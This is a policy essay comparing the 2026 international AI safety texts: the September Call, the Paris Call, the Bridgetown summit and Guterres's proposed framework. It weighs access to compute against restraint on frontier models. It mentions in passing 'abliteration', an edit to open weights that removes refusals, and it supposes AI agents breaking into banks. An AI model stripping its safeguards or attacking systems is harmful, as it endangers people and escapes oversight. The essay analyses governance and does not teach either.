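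Mandatory testing requires developers to accept a rule, but it becomes restraint only if a company may not release a model that fails. The signatories do not say what should happen when a model fails, and they are similarly vague about thresholds. Suppose evaluators find that a new model can break into banks without human help. The institution would call a meeting, where the developer's government could argue that no action was needed. An agreed threshold would still make that argument more awkward, because everyone would know that the model had crossed it.

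The signatories mention access twice. They want tighter oversight that does not widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The first passage limits how governments may pursue safety but does not promise anyone compute. For example, a developer might test a model in English and French, release it in rich markets, and delay its release in Kenya because testing in Swahili costs extra. That would widen the gap, and a Kenyan official could cite the Call to complain about the delay, but not to ask for GPUs.

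A cap on frontier training would narrow the gap, because the leaders would stop pulling ahead. Governments that want more equal access could therefore argue for restraining the leaders without appealing to catastrophic risk, although the signatories do not. But a poor country gains little from equality if the cap prevents better models that would have helped treat its patients.

The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of the names are Finnish, and one is the Commission's president. The next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries, either because another had joined or because the tally counted both Finnish signatures (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join at the launch. By 20 November the total was 32 states and the Commission,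 according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries on the first list, which also included Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen of the 20 countries had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A government can easily support both texts, since neither requires it to do much. Kazakhstan belongs to both the American-led Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to choose.

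Two days later, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. That day, Guterres said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He was addressing those competing in AI, most of whose governments had not signed the Call.

### The Paris Call

France had not signed in September, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a separate text. Companies signed it alongside governments, which had not happened with the earlier texts. Counts of its signatories differ because the hosts kept the list open.

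| Date of count | States | Companies or AI leaders | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 6 | 10 | Canadian government |
| 10 November | 9 | 9 | Dutch government |
| 20 November | 17 | 10 | Amandeep Singh Gill |
| 23 November | 18 | 11 | Emmanuel Macron |

The six countries in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, the only African signatory at that point, had joined them, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The number of companies fell from ten to nine because the Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

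The wording also changed slightly. The signatories of the Canadian version call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which matters because the other three can depend entirely on what a company chooses to report about itself.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. This is the most useful provision for poorer countries, because a regulator in Freetown could reuse a British test for cyberattack skills instead of designing one. Running the test on a large model would still take compute and staff, which the signatories do not offer. They also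 name no budget for the repository.

Developers made the strongest promise on restraint. They committed to build mechanisms that can shut down the models under their control, "including during training and internal use". But no agreed condition requires a company to use these mechanisms, so a developer could keep the promise while its model became more dangerous. The promise also cannot cover model weights that others have downloaded, and several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish theirs.

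Developers acknowledge that open models carry a risk from "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but they want to address it while keeping the benefits of open release. In this case the need for access limits restraint, because open models are the cheapest good AI that most developing countries can get. A strict rule against them would have hurt those countries as well as the companies.

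The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". How much this promise requires depends on the authority. An American company whose government sets no standard could comply without changing anything, unless it also sells in Europe, where the AI Act already imposes duties on developers of large general-purpose models.

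The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That criticism seems right, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did endorse independent testing and shutdown mechanisms in front of several governments, and regulators can cite that commitment when dealing with them. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, though Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussion.

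### Bridgetown

The summit in Barbados two weeks later brought access and restraint together more directly than any other meeting that year. More than 250 participants from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese service; the organisers had expected about 150. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, but military AI was not on the agenda.

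The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, Xinhua reported. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to work together on the regional GPU pools, which would give each country a basic level of compute. They also supported an initiative on human control of frontier models, presumably the September Call. Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, said that participants had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. On restraint, the summit mostly added support for an existing text.

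#### What a basic level of compute might cost

Nobody at Bridgetown has publicly put a number on the "basic level", so these figures are only illustrative. If each of the Caribbean Community's 15 members received 100,000 H100-hours a year, the total would be 1.5 million hours. About 285 H100s could supply that if they were in use 60 per cent of the time. At the roughly $60,000 per GPU that Cassava's plans implied, the pool would cost about $17 million to build. Renting the same hours at the world price would cost around $4 million a year.

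Small states benefit from sharing a pool of this size. Running one of the largest open models continuously on the three servers it needs would use about 210,000 GPU-hours a year, more than twice a single country's allocation but only 14 per cent of the pool. Fifteen governments with separate machines would each have to settle for a smaller model. By sharing, they could run one large model for everyone and still have most of their hours left for research and testing.

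They would have to agree on a host, though, and on whether health records may cross borders to reach it. They would also need a backup elsewhere, since one hurricane could cut the site's power just when members needed the compute for disaster relief.

The pool would take almost 28 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a promise by its members to stay below that limit would not restrain anyone.

#### Who pays

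The Bridgetown participants asked four kinds of donor to invest more but assigned none of them a share. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to organise some of the money. In New Delhi in February he put the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. The organisers had expected pledges at Bridgetown, but Xinhua's report of the closing mentions only the appeal for more investment.

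Giving each of the 118 countries in the advisory body's count the same 100,000 hours would take about 2,250 H100s and cost roughly $135 million, less than 5 per cent of the $3 billion target. If donors provided the full amount, most of it could pay for electricity, staff, data and replacement chips, areas where earlier projects have tended to fall short. For comparison, the four largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $3 billion about every day and a half in 2026.

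So the main difficulty is that the proposed AI fund is voluntary, not that it is unaffordable. The ozone fund raised less per year than this target would need if donors spread it over three or four years, but rich countries had agreed shares and could see what they were buying. Donors to the AI fund would get no limit or inspection in return, however much they gave. Some governments may pay anyway, out of generosity or to win influence, but past experience with aid targets suggests that they won't pay nearly enough.

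#### A framework within a year

Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to develop it within a year. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. It would also help every country put these into practice. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, he wants countries to use comparable evaluations and the same terms, and to learn from serious accidents.

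Governments could agree on a non-binding document in a year, though that is a short time. UN members took eleven months after the Global Digital Compact to pass a resolution on how the panel and the Dialogue would work, and that resolution covered only procedure. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep pressing for an agreement. British ministers may help, as Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

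Guterres went further in conversation than in his proposal, saying that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this is the strongest statement of leader restraint from any of the year's main meetings, because a developer would have to wait whenever evaluators could not establish that its next model was controllable. A framework would need someone to make that judgement and someone to enforce the wait, but his list of components includes only the first.

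#### Whether safety and inclusion are inseparable

Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. Her argument is convincing for the systems a country uses. If a hospital in Bridgetown buys a diagnostic model, someone has to test whether it works for Barbadian patients, and a foreign AI lab has little reason to do so. The testing takes compute and trained staff, so safety here depends on access to both.

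It is less convincing about dangers that start elsewhere. The emergency cut-off that Mottley wants would protect Barbadians mainly from systems they had chosen to use. If a frontier developer's AI agent attacked a Barbadian bank from a server in Virginia, the government could not stop the attack by disconnecting every customer in the country.

Mottley also thinks the developer should pay in such a case, allAfrica reported. Liability would do more than a cut-off, because a developer that expects to pay for damage abroad has a reason to prevent it. Policymakers in Paris recognised that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Barbados would still need to trace the agent and find a court that could make the company pay. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer that disliked its terms could leave the market at almost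 no cost. A Caribbean-wide rule, or a clause in Guterres's framework, would be harder to ignore.

### The texts compared

| Text or meeting | Access | Restraint | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | A voluntary charter that governments took note of | None | Nobody named |
| Geneva Dialogue | Discussion | Discussion | No new funding duty |
| September Call | Expertise and trusted evaluation for all regions | Mandatory testing, and meetings when models cross thresholds | Nobody named |
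| Paris Call | Shared testing methods and results | An ability to shut models down, without a duty to use it | Nobody named |
| Bridgetown Call | More investment, with regional GPU pools proposed | Support for human control of frontier models | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations, without fixed shares |

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which includes no restraint on AI capabilities. Neither signed the September Call at its launch or the Paris Call on 9 November. Five countries appear on both the first list of September Call signatories and the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. None of them hosts one of the most advanced AI developers, although Canada has Cohere. So far, governments have been most willing to support limits that would mainly affect other countries' companies.

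Britain, France and Japan are partial exceptions. They stayed out in September but signed in Paris, where the text was friendlier to developers and some of their own companies were also signing. They may prefer commitments their industry accepts, or Macron, as host, may just have put more effort into recruiting them.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government supports access to AI that American companies sell, and it opposes international bodies that might supervise those companies. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But the US has not boycotted the meetings. Bessent joined the Paris discussion, and the US planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Attending gives American officials a chance to shape the wording without being bound by it.

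China's government is much more supportive of the UN. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for AI to remain under human control, for developing countries to have a larger voice, and for talks on an international institution within the UN. These positions are close to those in the September Call, but China did not sign it at the launch. It may not have wanted to join a text that European leaders had written, or it may have disliked the references to verification and mandatory testing. Chinese experts were expected at Bridgetown, but a government that wanted to lead on safety would probably send more senior representatives.

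The United States and China have more in common on access than on restraint. In 2024 each sponsored a resolution on spreading the benefits of AI, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Competition between them could help recipients, since a country that gets a poor offer from one can turn to the other. This competition does nothing to restrain AI capabilities in either country, and it may well make restraint less likely, because each government can cite popular projects abroad as evidence of responsible leadership while its developers keep building more capable systems.

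### Developing countries and campaigners

The Group of 77 has been clearer about access than about frontier risk. At a summit in Havana in 2023, its members and China rejected technological monopolies and called for an open and non-discriminatory environment for technology. They did not propose limits on AI capabilities. Their position is fairly close to the demands of the 1970s, and it means that frontier states face no collective request for restraint from the Global South.

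Some members have gone further than the bloc. Kenya and South Africa signed the September Call, Sierra Leone signed in Paris, and Barbados hosted the summit that supported human control. These governments do not seem to see frontier safety as a rich-country concern that distracts from development. But they are a small minority of the bloc, and a common position would have to satisfy both members such as India, which wants room to build larger models, and countries that mainly need electricity.

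Civil society groups in the South often object to how access is provided. During the Global Digital Compact talks, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition in which southern organisations are prominent, pressed for public control of digital infrastructure and binding rules for large technology companies. On this view, a regional pool of Nvidia chips running a foreign company's model could worsen the problem it was meant to solve. The objection is strong when the company sets the terms, but much weaker when a public university owns the machines and runs open-weight models on them.

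Other campaigners want much stronger limits than any government has proposed. In September 2025, CeSIA helped to organise a public appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviour that no country would allow. A few weeks before that deadline, none of the year's texts contains any red lines. More than 60 groups want a moratorium, which would stop development outright.

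A moratorium on training more capable models could both help and hurt poorer countries. Developers would need fewer chips for training, so more would be available for running existing models and rental prices would probably fall. A ministry that only wants to use today's open models could benefit. But a community whose language current models handle badly might wait longer for a better model, unless the moratorium allowed smaller models and further training on local data. Campaigners who want southern governments' support would do well to include such an exception, and perhaps to propose giving some of the idle compute to regional pools.

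### Whether access and restraint depend on each other

None of the texts makes access to compute conditional on following rules, or restraint conditional on access. A country can reject the September Call and still join a regional GPU pool, and developers can sign the Paris Call whether or not anybody funds compute in Africa. The two subjects were raised together at Bridgetown, but nobody has said that progress on one would depend on progress on the other.

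The clearest conditions proposed in 2026 came in speeches and concerned access to markets. In his video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get market access. Mottley wanted an emergency cut-off to be a condition of sale. Both would have buyers set conditions for developers, much as certified countries would under the plan by Trager and colleagues. In most of the bargains researchers have proposed, a frontier state sets conditions for recipients.

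Macron's version could have leverage, because France, Britain, Japan and Canada are together a large market that Google and Meta would hesitate to leave. But the terms are fairly mild. Google could sign the principles, install shutdown mechanisms, publish some test results and go on training larger models. The buyers would need to agree on an actual limit before they could use their market power to enforce it.

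Guterres's framework is the most likely place for a formal link because it includes duties for countries and developers, as well as support for countries that cannot carry them out alone. Negotiators could borrow from the ozone treaty and let a poor country postpone its reporting duties if the promised help did not arrive. They could also let recipients withhold their endorsement until the main developers accepted independent evaluation. Neither idea was in the proposals reported from Bridgetown, and the United States would be much more likely to accept the first than the second.
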